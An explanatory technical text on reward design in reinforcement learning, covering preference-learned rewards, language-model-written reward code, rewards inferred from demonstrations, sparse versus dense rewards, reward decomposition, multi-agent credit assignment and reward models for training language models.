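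### A slight win over dense true rewards

The true rewards in the eight MuJoCo robot tasks depend on distances, positions and speeds, so an agent trained on them is a dense-truth baseline. The other agents learned from 700 human comparisons of clips, or from 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons by a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Christiano and colleagues aimed only to come close to the baseline with far less feedback.

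With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched the baseline on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic answers, they did slightly better than the baseline. This result is directly relevant to the strong claim because the program's answers depended only on the true reward, whereas LaRe's agents also benefited from GPT-4o's knowledge of the task.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be "slightly better shaped", because the reward network gives positive rewards to any behaviour that usually precedes a high reward. Suppose a hopping robot always crouches before it leaps, and only the leap earns true reward. A network trained mostly on clips containing both may split the reward between them, so the agent gets some reward as soon as it crouches.

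Clips that end between the crouch and the leap would correct this error, because the program counts only the reward inside the clip. With enough comparisons, the learned reward should approach the true one, apart from its scale and zero point, and the advantage should disappear. These tasks used at most 1,400 synthetic answers, so the results don't show whether the advantage disappears.

The gain was also small and based on five runs per setting. The agents differed in more than their rewards. Christiano and colleagues gave the agents with learned rewards a bonus for varied actions, to keep them exploring while the reward changed. They also normalised the learned rewards, which can itself help an agent learn.

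Human answers were usually slightly less useful than synthetic ones, but they were much more useful for training the four-legged robot Ant. For this task, people were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to use speed only to break ties. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped the agent less than people's choices did. People were adding guidance about how to succeed, which the program that gave the synthetic answers could not do. Like every result with human answers, this one comes from a single run.

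### Mixed results on Atari games

On seven Atari games, learned rewards fell short of the baseline more often. With 3,300 synthetic answers, agents matched or nearly matched it in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Qbert they learned more slowly but eventually came close, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they never matched it. With human answers, the agent failed to clear the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

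The clearest win was in Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. A car that drives at random rarely overtakes, so the baseline agent had little reward to learn from. Synthetic answers had the same problem because they reflected the same reward. People tended to favour any progress towards the cars ahead, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed the baseline. It did about as well as another algorithm, DQN, had done with the game's own reward. The true reward was therefore enough for some algorithms, and the size of the win depended on which one was the baseline.

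The reward network also had to keep learning throughout the agent's training. When it learned only from clips collected at the start, it captured only part of the true reward, and the agents found behaviour that scored well on that part. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies.

### Later work on preferences

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added games that are much harder to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned only from preferences made no progress. People can only compare clips of what the agent has already done, and if neither clip shows anything useful, the agent learns very little from the comparison.

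Ibarz and colleagues addressed this by first training the agent to imitate an expert. This helped greatly in four of the nine games, and 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. In Private Eye, however, training on preferences after imitation made the agent much worse unless the researchers also used the demonstrations as examples of preferred clips. They mainly compared their method with imitation alone and preferences alone, so their results show how to make preference learning work but not whether it beats the true reward.

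Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, made the true-reward baseline their unit of measurement:

normalised return = average true return with learned rewards / average true return with the true reward.

A value above 1 would mean that training on the learned reward worked better than training on the true one. Lee and colleagues used two walking tasks and two object-handling tasks, all with dense true rewards. Their comparison was also more careful than the one from 2017. All agents, including the baselines, went through the same exploratory pre-training, and each algorithm was tuned separately for each task and run ten times.

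Lee and colleagues compared an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method with PEBBLE, which recalculates the rewards of all past experience whenever the reward network changes. PEBBLE did better in most cases. They describe both methods as "fairly efficient" when given correct answers, a more modest claim than the slight win reported in 2017.

Agents often performed poorly when the simulated teacher gave wrong answers. One teacher erred 10% of the time. Another chose according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it picked the better of two clips only 73% of the time when their true total rewards differed by 1. On a hard four-legged walking task, teachers that could declare ties or skip unhelpful pairs were more useful than a perfectly accurate teacher that always had to choose. The value of a learned reward therefore depends on which judgements the teacher has to make, as well as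 on how many.

### Reward functions written by a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions as computer code. The system, also called Eureka, searches for a good reward in five rounds:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the code that defines what the agent observes. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. Each function that runs trains one agent, and the software scores that agent on the task's true measure of success.
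3. GPT-4 receives the best function together with a report on its training run, and writes 16 new versions. The process then returns to step 2.

Ma and colleagues ran this search five times per task and kept the best result, so finding one reward function could take up to 400 training runs. The goal is the same as in the optimal reward problem, but Sorg and colleagues searched over a few weights, while GPT-4 can also add terms or change the form of the function.

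GPT-4 gets decomposed feedback from the report on each training run, which lists the true score and the value of every component of the reward at several points in training. If one component never changes, for example, the agent may be unable to improve it, and GPT-4 can rewrite that component. The true score alone doesn't show which part of the code to change, and when GPT-4 received only that score, the average normalised result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

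#### Against human-written dense rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. In nine tasks, robots walk, fly, balance or handle objects. In the other 20, a pair of robot hands performs a skill such as passing an object or turning a cup. The researchers who created the tasks had written dense rewards for them. Ma and colleagues used the same algorithm to train five new agents on each of Eureka's final rewards and five on each human-written reward.

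The paper reports that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in the first group and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29 in total.

The algorithm's settings were tuned for the human-written rewards, which if anything disadvantaged Eureka, but Eureka's search had repeated access to the true score. The human designers probably relied on trial and error too. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered their own rewards suboptimal.

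Both rewards in this comparison are proxies, because the agents are scored on a separate measure of success. The comparison shows that the usual hand-written dense reward can be improved. Most of Eureka's rewards were only weakly correlated with the human ones, and a few were negatively correlated yet performed much better. When the search started from a human-written reward, the result was better than both that reward and the one Eureka found unaided. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

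#### Against the task's own score

Ma and colleagues also compared Eureka's agents with agents trained directly on the true reward, the measure of success, which they call the sparse reward. For the 20 two-handed tasks, this reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Eureka's agents did better on average over these tasks, but the baseline is weak because untrained robot hands will rarely complete a task by accident.

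In some of the other nine tasks, the "sparse" reward may not be sparse. The simulated humanoid's score, for example, is its forward speed, which an agent could receive at every step. A win on such a task would come closer to supporting the strong claim. But Eureka's agent would have benefited from hundreds of earlier training runs whose true scores guided the choice of reward, while the agent trained on speed had only its own experience.

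Even the true score did not fully describe what people wanted. In one test, GPT-4 revised the reward using a person's comments on the humanoid's gait. The resulting agent ran somewhat more slowly, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the agent trained on the best original Eureka reward.

#### More constrained successors

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 limit how much of the reward the language model determines. In LaRe, the model selects only what to measure, which worked better than having it write the whole reward. Cheng and colleagues restrict rewards to combinations of structured parts. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses the model's estimates only in a potential function, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Eureka's free-form reward code doesn't guarantee this, and Eureka relies on testing each reward against the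 true score.

### Rewards recovered from demonstrations

An expert's recorded actions show what good behaviour looks like but contain no rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer a reward from them. In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with a network that assigns an energy to every action in every situation. In training, the software adds random noise to the expert's actions. The network learns energies that decrease from the noisy actions towards the original ones, so actions that the expert would take end up with low energy.

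To relate energy to reward, Ji and colleagues assume that the expert chooses action a in situation s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Here Q is the long-run value of the action, and α sets how random the expert's choices are. The ideal energy is then

E(s, a) = −Q(s, a)/α + c(s),

where c(s) is an unknown number for each situation. It is unknown because demonstrations show which action the expert prefers in a situation, not how good the situation is. The energy reflects long-run value, so an agent that looks only one step ahead can already choose well, as with the ideal potential in the corridor.

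The unknown c(s) can cause trouble if the agent trains directly on −E. Suppose the expert's action has an energy of 2 in one situation and 12 in another, only because c(s) differs by 10. The agent would then receive −2 in the first and −12 in the second, and might stay in the first for no good reason. Ji and colleagues therefore compare each action with 16 random ones in the same situation:

reward = average energy of the random actions − energy of the chosen action.

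If the random actions have average energies of 5 and 15 in the two situations, the expert's action now earns 3 in both.

They tested these rewards on two tasks from RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. In Square, an arm has to fit a square nut over a peg. In Transport, one arm takes a hammer out of a container and passes it to another arm, which puts it in a bin. The agents learned with the SAC algorithm for 200,000 steps.

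Early training was slow and noisy when agents were rewarded only for success. Agents trained on the raw energy stopped improving early. Agents trained on the centred reward came close to the success rate of those trained on an "oracle" dense reward from the simulator. Combining the centred reward with the success reward gave the best results. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the energy guiding each step while the success reward keeps the agent working towards completion.

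The formula suggests why the success reward may be necessary. Every action that is better than a random one earns a positive reward, so an agent may gain by prolonging the task. Subtracting the average also changes the reward by a different amount in each situation, which in general is not potential-based shaping. A sufficiently large reward for success would counteract both problems.

The ground truth in this experiment is success, so the dense "oracle" reward is a proxy. The true-reward baseline is the agent trained on success alone. It had no access to the demonstrations, so its slow start reflects their absence as much as the lack of a dense reward. The energy network can also generate actions directly, without reinforcement learning, and it solved Square in 95.3% of trials this way. SAC agents trained on the energy-based reward also reached 95.3%. On this task, the recovered reward passed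 the expert's skill on to a new agent but did not improve on it.

### Plain goal rewards that match or beat dense ones

In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a simulated two-jointed arm has to move its fingertip to a target quickly and stay there. The researchers trained agents with three different rewards, using the same algorithm and settings and 30 runs for each:

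| Training reward | Reward at each step | End of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding | 1 inside the target, otherwise minus the distance to it | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 1 inside the target, otherwise 0 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | When the fingertip reaches the target and almost stops |

The minimum-time reward is the same constant penalty as in the acrobot task, so it doesn't indicate where the target is. Agents learned fastest with the guiding reward and slowest with the minimum-time reward, which also produced the most variation between runs. By the end of training the order had reversed, and policies trained on the minimum-time reward reached the target about three times as fast as the others with a large target and about twice as fast with a small one. They also stayed inside it longer.

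Vasan and colleagues then scored the policies on the guiding reward itself. Agents trained on the minimum-time reward did about as well as those trained on the guiding reward when the target was large, and better when it was small. If the guiding reward is the ground truth, then in the small-target case, agents trained on a less informative proxy outperformed agents trained on a dense true reward.

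The hand-written reward was also the score, so the agents trained on it must have fallen short of the best policy for it. This result therefore cannot be explained by the common objection that hand-written dense rewards reflect the designer's ideas about how to do the task and so lead the agent away from the real goal.

This may be because the episodes end differently. A minimum-time episode stops when the agent reaches the target, and the agent then starts on a new one. An agent that needs 50 steps to reach a target can practise on 20 targets in 1,000 steps. With the guiding reward, the same agent would spend the other 950 steps sitting at the first target. The minimum-time task also requires the fingertip to slow down, which helps it stay inside a small target, and agents trained on the other two rewards struggled to do this. The experiment changed the reward and the episode rules together,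 so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

#### Predicting when a plain reward will work

An agent given a constant penalty learns nothing until it reaches the goal. Vasan and colleagues found they could predict whether training would succeed by counting how often an untrained agent reached the goal by chance in 20,000 steps, and they considered an average of ten times sufficient. SAC learns from random batches of 256 stored steps, and at that rate about one batch in eight contains a step that reaches the goal.

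The count depends on the time limit after which the agent starts again from a new position. On a real Franka robot arm, untrained agents reached the target about 13 times with a six-second limit but only 7.8 times with a 30-second limit, probably because they spent longer stuck in unhelpful positions. With suitable limits, agents on four real robots learned to reach their targets from camera images after 1.1 to 4.4 hours of robot experience, with a reward of only −1 per step. On the two robot arms where Vasan and colleagues also tried a guiding reward, the minimum-time policies were slightly faster and stayed on target longer. This agrees with the simulations, though the difference in speed was much smaller on the real arms.

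#### A dense reward that only saves time

Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to align crystals for physics experiments. The agent sees the pattern of spots that X-rays make when they scatter off a crystal, and rotates the crystal until one of its axes of symmetry points along the beam. The dense reward for step t is

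100 · (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀ · √t),

where d is the angle still to go and d₀ is the angle at the start. Reaching the target earns another 100. The sparse version replaces the formula with −1 per step and keeps the final 100.

In tests on a simulated cubic crystal, with five runs for each reward, agents learned faster with the dense reward, but agents with the sparse reward performed equally well by the end of training.

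The formula resembles potential-based shaping, since it rewards progress and penalizes moving away. The rewards and penalties don't cancel exactly, because the factor √t makes the penalty for moving away slightly smaller than the reward for moving towards the target one step earlier. If the crystal starts 45 degrees off and the agent alternates between moving 10 degrees closer and 10 degrees back, it collects a reward of about 12 in 50 steps. Finishing gives 100, so the dense reward and the goal still favour the same behaviour.

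### What separates the wins from the losses

Much of the difference between these studies comes from whether the agent ever finds the plain reward by exploring. If an untrained arm reaches its target in one episode out of 20, it will succeed about 50 times in 1,000 episodes, which gives it something to learn from. If a task has five stages and the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of getting through each, it will succeed on average only once in 3.2 million episodes. The robots that Vasan and colleagues used were like the arm. Montezuma's Revenge is closer to the five-stage task, so the agent needs demonstrations or credit for partial progress.

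The added signal must also agree with the goal. The crystal agent's dense reward did, so it sped up learning without lowering final performance. Agents trained on the raw energy reward, which didn't agree with the goal, stopped improving early. Including the true reward helps only if it is large enough to outweigh a bad signal. It was too small in the pole-balancing task where Gupta and colleagues combined it with a misleading hint.

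The length of training can then change the result. If Vasan and colleagues had stopped early, the guiding reward would have looked better. If Oppliger and colleagues had stopped early, the temporary advantage of their dense reward would have seemed lasting. Ji and colleagues stopped after 200,000 steps, so we don't know from their experiment whether the agent with only the success reward would have caught up.

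## Rewards split by component or by agent

In the earlier experiments, learned rewards replaced the true ones. Splitting a reward by component or by agent can keep the true reward and also give the learning algorithm its separate parts. The delivery robot still receives a total reward of 5, but the algorithm can now predict the 6 for the parcel and the −1 for battery charge separately.

### One value estimate for each part

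Suppose the reward is the sum of two parts. For any fixed policy, the average return is then also a sum,

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the average returns from each part if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows that policy. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove this for any number of weighted parts.

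One part of a reward can be easier to predict than the sum because it may depend on fewer variables. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor with 20 positions, and a parcel may be waiting at either end. The total return depends on the robot's position and both parcels, which gives 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 situations. For a robot that pursues only the left parcel, the return depends on its position and that parcel, which gives 20 × 2 = 40. With ten possible parcels, a single estimate of the total has to cover 20 × 2¹⁰ = 20,480 situations, while ten separate estimates cover 40 each.

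The catch is that each estimate assumes the robot will pursue its own parcel. Suppose the robot is one step from both parcels, each is worth 10, and collecting either one ends the job. With γ = 0.9, the separate estimates are:

| Action | Left-parcel estimate | Right-parcel estimate | Sum | Best achievable return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Go right | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
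| Wait one step | 9 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

The sum favours waiting at every step because one estimate assumes the robot will go left after waiting and the other assumes it will go right, though it can't do both. The robot therefore waits forever and collects nothing.

Estimates that all assume the same policy avoid this error. If the robot will go left after waiting, waiting is worth 9 + 0 = 9. Even a shared random policy works here, because waiting is then worth about 4.3 for each parcel, or 8.6 in total, which is less than 10.

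### The Hybrid Reward Architecture

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, built a network (HRA) that estimates a separate value for each part of the reward. The agent picks the action whose values have the highest sum. This generally does not lead to the best policy, but they accept that because the separate values are easier to learn.

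The first test of HRA used a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which held a fruit in each episode. Eating a fruit earned a reward of 1. HRA had one output per location, and the baseline, DQN, used the same network but learned from the total reward. HRA did clearly better. Both learned from randomly chosen moves, so better exploration can't explain the gap, but HRA was also given the location each reward came from. HRA worked best when its outputs estimated values for a random policy, as in the parcel example.

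The harder test was the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The baseline was A3C, a standard algorithm that learned from the plain score:

| Player | Score, fixed start | Score, random start |
|---|---|---|
| A3C, screen pixels | 2,168 | 626 |
| A3C, object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
| Best earlier published results | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |

HRA also used less experience, about 150 million frames against 800 million for A3C. But it had much more help, including a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost, bonuses for exploration, and nearly 1,800 separate estimates of how to reach particular places on the game's four maps. The object positions explain little of the gap, because A3C barely benefited from them. The result shows that the combination worked, but not how much splitting the reward contributed.

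The parts also conflicted. In an early version, the score rose to about 10,000 and then fell. As the ghost estimates improved, they outweighed the last few pellets in a level, so the agent avoided ghosts instead of finishing it. Van Seijen and colleagues had to rescale the parts to fix this.

### Parts the agent finds for itself

HRA's designers chose the parts by hand. An algorithm that looks for them has endless possible splits to choose from, some of which add no information, such as putting half of every reward in each part. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, therefore look for parts that an agent can collect separately, so that a policy pursuing one part collects little of the others. On a small grid with a reward in each corner, their method learned one part for each corner, though some training runs failed and put all four corners in the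 same part.

*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar idea to improve an agent's score. It builds on Rainbow, a strong algorithm for Atari games that predicts the probability of each of 51 possible returns. The new version predicts the probabilities for two or three parts of the return and combines them, treating the parts as independent. If each of two parts is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. An extra training term encourages the parts to favour different actions.

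In the submarine game Seaquest, one part of the reward came to cover rescuing divers and refilling oxygen, and the other covered shooting sharks. An agent that followed only the shark part soon ran out of oxygen.

The new agent beat Rainbow on all six games tested. This comparison is fairer than the one in Ms. Pac-Man because both agents received only the total reward and their predictions used the same number of possible returns. However, Lin, Zhao and colleagues chose games with several sources of reward and ran each agent only three times. The extra training term may also have helped in ways unrelated to the split.

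### The same dense reward, with and without its parts

MacGlashan and colleagues tested splitting rewards by component on eight simulated control tasks whose rewards were already sums of several parts. Their algorithm, SAC-D, is a version of SAC that learns one value estimate for each part. All the estimates are for the same policy, so they add up correctly and the waiting problem can't arise. The baseline was SAC trained on the same total reward, which was the true reward and was dense in these tasks.

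A simple version of SAC-D did significantly worse than SAC. One reason is that it underestimated the total reward. SAC trains two value networks and uses the lower prediction to avoid overestimating, but the simple version took the lower prediction for each part of the reward separately. Suppose one network predicts 5 and 2 for two parts, and the other predicts 3 and 5. The totals are 7 and 8, so SAC would use 7, while the simple version would use 3 + 2 = 5. The full SAC-D takes all its predictions from the network with the lower total. A further change reduced conflicts between the parts when they updated the same network.

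With both changes, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC overall, though its results varied more. It was clearly ahead on a two-legged walking task with obstacles. MacGlashan and colleagues aimed to match SAC while showing designers what the agent expected from each part of the reward, and they made no strong claim that SAC-D would outperform SAC elsewhere. They used the settings published for SAC, which may have limited SAC-D's performance.

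The extra information did help in finding a better training reward. On the obstacle task, the penalty for falling dominated early decisions, and many agents learned to stand still. Other agents trained on a proxy reward that cut this penalty to almost nothing at first and then gradually restored it. They made more forward progress early in training than agents trained on the full reward, though those agents also learned to walk well eventually.

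### Credit among agents

When several agents share a reward, each one's feedback also depends on what the others do. The difference reward removes much of this effect. As *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) defines it, agent i receives

Dᵢ = team score − team score if agent i had taken a default action instead.

Suppose three delivery robots serve areas worth 4, 3 and 2, and the team earns an area's value once however many robots serve it. Robots 1 and 2 both serve the area worth 4, and robot 3 serves the area worth 3, so the team scores 7. If robot 1 took the default action of staying parked, the team would still score 7, so its difference reward D₁ is 0. D₂ is 0 for the same reason. If robot 3 stayed parked, the team would score 4, so D₃ is 3. Unlike the credits in return decomposition, difference rewards don't have to add up to the total.

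Now suppose that robot 1 can move to the empty area worth 2, and that robot 3 sometimes breaks down:

| Robot 1 serves | Robot 3 | Team score | Team score without robot 1 | D₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area worth 4 | Works | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Area worth 2 | Works | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Area worth 4 | Breaks down | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Area worth 2 | Breaks down | 6 | 4 | 2 |

If robot 1 is rewarded with the team score, it may get 7 for staying and 6 for moving, and wrongly conclude that it should stay. The difference reward is always 2 higher for moving, which is exactly what the team gains. Rewarding each robot with the full value of its own area would also remove the noise, but robot 1 would then prefer the crowded area, where it would get 4 instead of 2.

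*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves that this kind of subtraction doesn't change an agent's average policy-gradient update if the subtracted score doesn't depend on the agent's own actions. This condition can fail over several steps, because robot 1's earlier moves may affect what the others can do later.

The score without an agent is also hypothetical, so the designer needs a simulator or a learned model to calculate it, and choosing a default action can be difficult. COMA, a well-known method, avoids this choice by using a learned value function to average over the agent's possible actions, but errors in that function can cancel out the benefit. Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021) found in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* that, on one task with eight agents, COMA did worse than simpler methods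 with no special credit assignment.

#### Leaving out rewards an agent cannot affect

Freed and colleagues' method, partial reward decoupling, applies when each agent has its own reward and the team score is the sum of those rewards. Each agent learns from its own reward and those of the agents it can influence. In their factory example, one robot supplies wheels, another supplies car bodies, and a third assembles them. The wheel robot can ignore the body robot's reward but must include the assembler's, because assembly needs wheels.

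If an agent can't affect a reward, that reward adds only noise to the agent's updates, so removing it leaves the average update unchanged. Suppose 24 agents have equally noisy, independent rewards, and each agent affects only the rewards of the eight agents in its team, including its own. Summing eight rewards instead of 24 cuts the variance of the sum by two-thirds. In practice, a neural network has to estimate which rewards each agent affects, and it may leave out some that matter.

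Freed and colleagues compared three versions of the same algorithm on simulated navigation tasks, with five runs each. Depending on the version, each agent learned from its own reward alone, the full team reward, or the rewards it was estimated to affect.

- In a task with 30 agents, each agent earned reward only for its partner's progress. Agents that learned from their own reward alone made almost no progress, and partial decoupling learned faster and scored higher than the full team reward.
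- In a task with eight agents, a collision between two of them cost all the others. Every agent could affect most of the rewards, and partial decoupling was only slightly ahead of the full team reward.
- With 24 agents in three teams, a collision cost only the colliding agents' teammates, and partial decoupling was much further ahead.

On most tasks, partial decoupling reached higher final performance than either alternative. Late in training on the 30-agent task, updates from the full team reward had more than ten times the variance of those from partial decoupling.

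These results support the strong claim more directly than most. The agents received reward for progress throughout an episode, so the full team reward was a dense true reward. The team-reward agents also had access to the individual rewards, and the algorithm differed only in which of those rewards counted in each update. Agents did better when they ignored the parts of the true reward that they apparently could not change.

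Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, added the method to a stronger algorithm, MAPPO. They tuned every algorithm's settings and compared them on seven tasks, including three StarCraft battles. The best version beat all the others on every task except one, where QMIX did better. Another version, which received only the shared team reward and estimated each agent's contribution, also improved on MAPPO. This makes it more plausible that the lack of individual credit contributed to LaRe's loss in StarCraft, as Qu and colleagues suggested.

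#### Individual rewards against the team reward

*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) compared individual rewards with the true team reward, using MAPPO for both. In a game where agents gather food, agents learned faster with individual rewards when there were many of them. But in a scenario that required cooperation, agents with individual rewards settled on a worse policy, while those with the team reward learned to cooperate.

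Their own method counts another agent's rewards only from the moment when an action could first have affected that agent. They prove that this multiplies a bound on the experience needed by Γ/N². N is the number of agents, and Γ is a sum over all pairs of agents, in which a pair counts for less the longer one agent takes to affect the other. If ten agents need 20 steps to affect one another and the discount factor γ is 0.9, each pair of different agents counts for 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Γ is then about 21 instead of 100, so the bound falls by almost four-fifths. The bound stays the same if every agent affects all the others immediately.

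### Several rewards for one language model

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each an advantage:

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The usual practice is to add up the rewards before this step. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, instead calculate an advantage for each reward separately and then add the results. For two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, this gives:

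| Total rewards of the two answers | Add first (GRPO) | Normalise first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GRPO gives an answer that earns both rewards the same advantage as one that earns only one. GDPO gives the answer that earns both twice the advantage, then rescales the advantages across the whole training batch.

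GDPO doesn't resolve every conflict between rewards. Liu and colleagues consider three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Each answer totals 1, so GRPO gives no learning signal. They write that GDPO preserves the difference. Each reward does produce nonzero advantages, but these cancel exactly when added with equal weights.

Normalising each reward also changes its weight. If correctness has a standard deviation of 2 and format has a standard deviation of 0.5, GDPO gives them equal influence, whereas correctness varies four times as much as format in the plain sum. If the plain sum is the true reward, GDPO is therefore training on a proxy. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes the method as implicit weighting for this reason, and argues that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

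Even so, the proxy did better in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained a small model to call software tools, with five runs per method, and GDPO reached higher rewards for both correctness and format, and therefore a higher sum. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, GDPO raised the accuracy of two models by up to 6.3% and 2.3% compared with GRPO, while keeping more answers within the length limit. An easy reward could still dominate a harder one, whatever the weights, but giving the easy reward only when the answer also met a threshold on the hard one worked better than changing the weights.

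Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, give a theorem on what separate treatment can cost. For two rewards with weights w₁ and w₂ and groups of G answers, the loss compared with optimising the sum is at most

(w₁w₂ · |covariance of the two rewards| + σ²) / G,

where σ² measures how much the separate and joint advantages differ. The theorem compares the best policies for each objective, so separate treatment can only lose. GDPO's gains must therefore come from how training proceeds. The bound also shrinks to zero as the group grows, which is hard to reconcile with the change in weights, since larger groups don't undo it.

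In a synthetic task, Adams and colleagues measured how the loss depends on whether the rewards rise together. Their alignment measure is negative when the rewards conflict:

| Alignment | Share of the joint result achieved by separate treatment |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 83.1% |
| 0 | 94.4% |
| 0.3 | 97.5% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% |

The theorem does not explain this pattern because it uses the absolute covariance, which does not distinguish strong agreement from strong conflict. The evidence that conflict is what makes separate treatment harmful comes more from the measurements than from the bound.

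### When a split helps

Splitting the reward by component helps most when each part depends on only a few variables. In Ms. Pac-Man, the object positions allow about 10⁷⁷ situations, but each of HRA's location estimates covers only about 1,000. If every part depends on the full situation, the agent has to learn more values, and none of them is simpler. The parts should also have few conflicts, or at least share one policy that can resolve them.

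Splitting rewards by agent becomes more useful as the team grows, provided each agent affects only some of the others. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks*, a 2026 study of drone teams, found that the advantage of individual rewards over a shared one grew with the number of drones and shrank when rewards were easy to obtain.

A good algorithm can also learn from the team reward alone. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites earlier StarCraft results in which a standard algorithm trained this way matched methods with special credit assignment, and it trains teams of language models without individual credit. *s³* (2026) also gives no individual credit. Eight separate teams attempt each problem, and every member of a team receives the same advantage, based on how the team's score compares with the others. Behaviour common to good and bad teams tends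 to cancel out, which removes some of the noise without identifying who contributed what.

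## Language models trained on a proxy instead of the true reward

Developers often train language models on a proxy instead of the true reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the true reward is people's opinion of an answer, but asking people about every answer during training would cost too much. Developers therefore train a reward model on people's choices between answers, much as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips, and use it to score answers during training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025) studied which properties of a reward model make this training fast. In one experiment, a language model trained on a proxy at first gained more true reward than one trained on the true reward.

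### Accuracy and reward variance

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Reward variance measures this for the answers that the language model is likely to write. If V is the average reward of the model's answers to a prompt, the reward variance is

average of (reward − V)²,

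which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two randomly drawn answers.

Suppose a language model gives one of three answers to a prompt, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1:

| | Starting probability | True reward | Accurate proxy | Rough proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good answer | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Excellent answer | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
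| Accuracy over the three pairs | | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | | 0.094 | 0.010 | 0.247 |
| Initial rise in true reward | | 0.044 | 0.0009 | 0.074 |

The accurate proxy ranks every pair of answers correctly, but it gives nearly the same score to the poor answer and the good one, which together make up 99% of the model's outputs. The rough proxy wrongly scores the good answer above the excellent one, but its scores for the poor and good answers are far apart.

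The last row assumes a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer. When such a policy takes small steps along the exact gradient, the true reward initially rises at a rate of

sum over answers of p² · (true reward − its average) · (training reward − its average),

where p is the answer's probability. The rough proxy starts 66% faster than the true reward. It later loses this lead, because it steers the model towards the good answer, which is worth only 0.6.

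A useful proxy therefore needs to give likely answers widely different rewards, with the better answers rewarded more. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) estimates a proxy's quality without running any training, using a similar product of the true and proxy rewards, each measured from its average.

### Three theorems about training time

Razin and colleagues first prove a minimum training time. For the average true reward to rise by a fixed amount, training must last at least

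C / (average initial reward variance)^(1/3).

C depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the answers, the penalty for straying from the starting model and the network's sensitivity to its parameters. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, the minimum time grows tenfold. When likely answers earn nearly the same reward, shifting probability between them hardly changes the average reward, so the gradient is close to zero. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

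The bound also holds for a model trained on the true reward. If the true reward gives similar scores to the answers the model is likely to produce, training is slow even though every score is correct. High variance in the scores doesn't guarantee fast training, because the theorem gives only a minimum training time.

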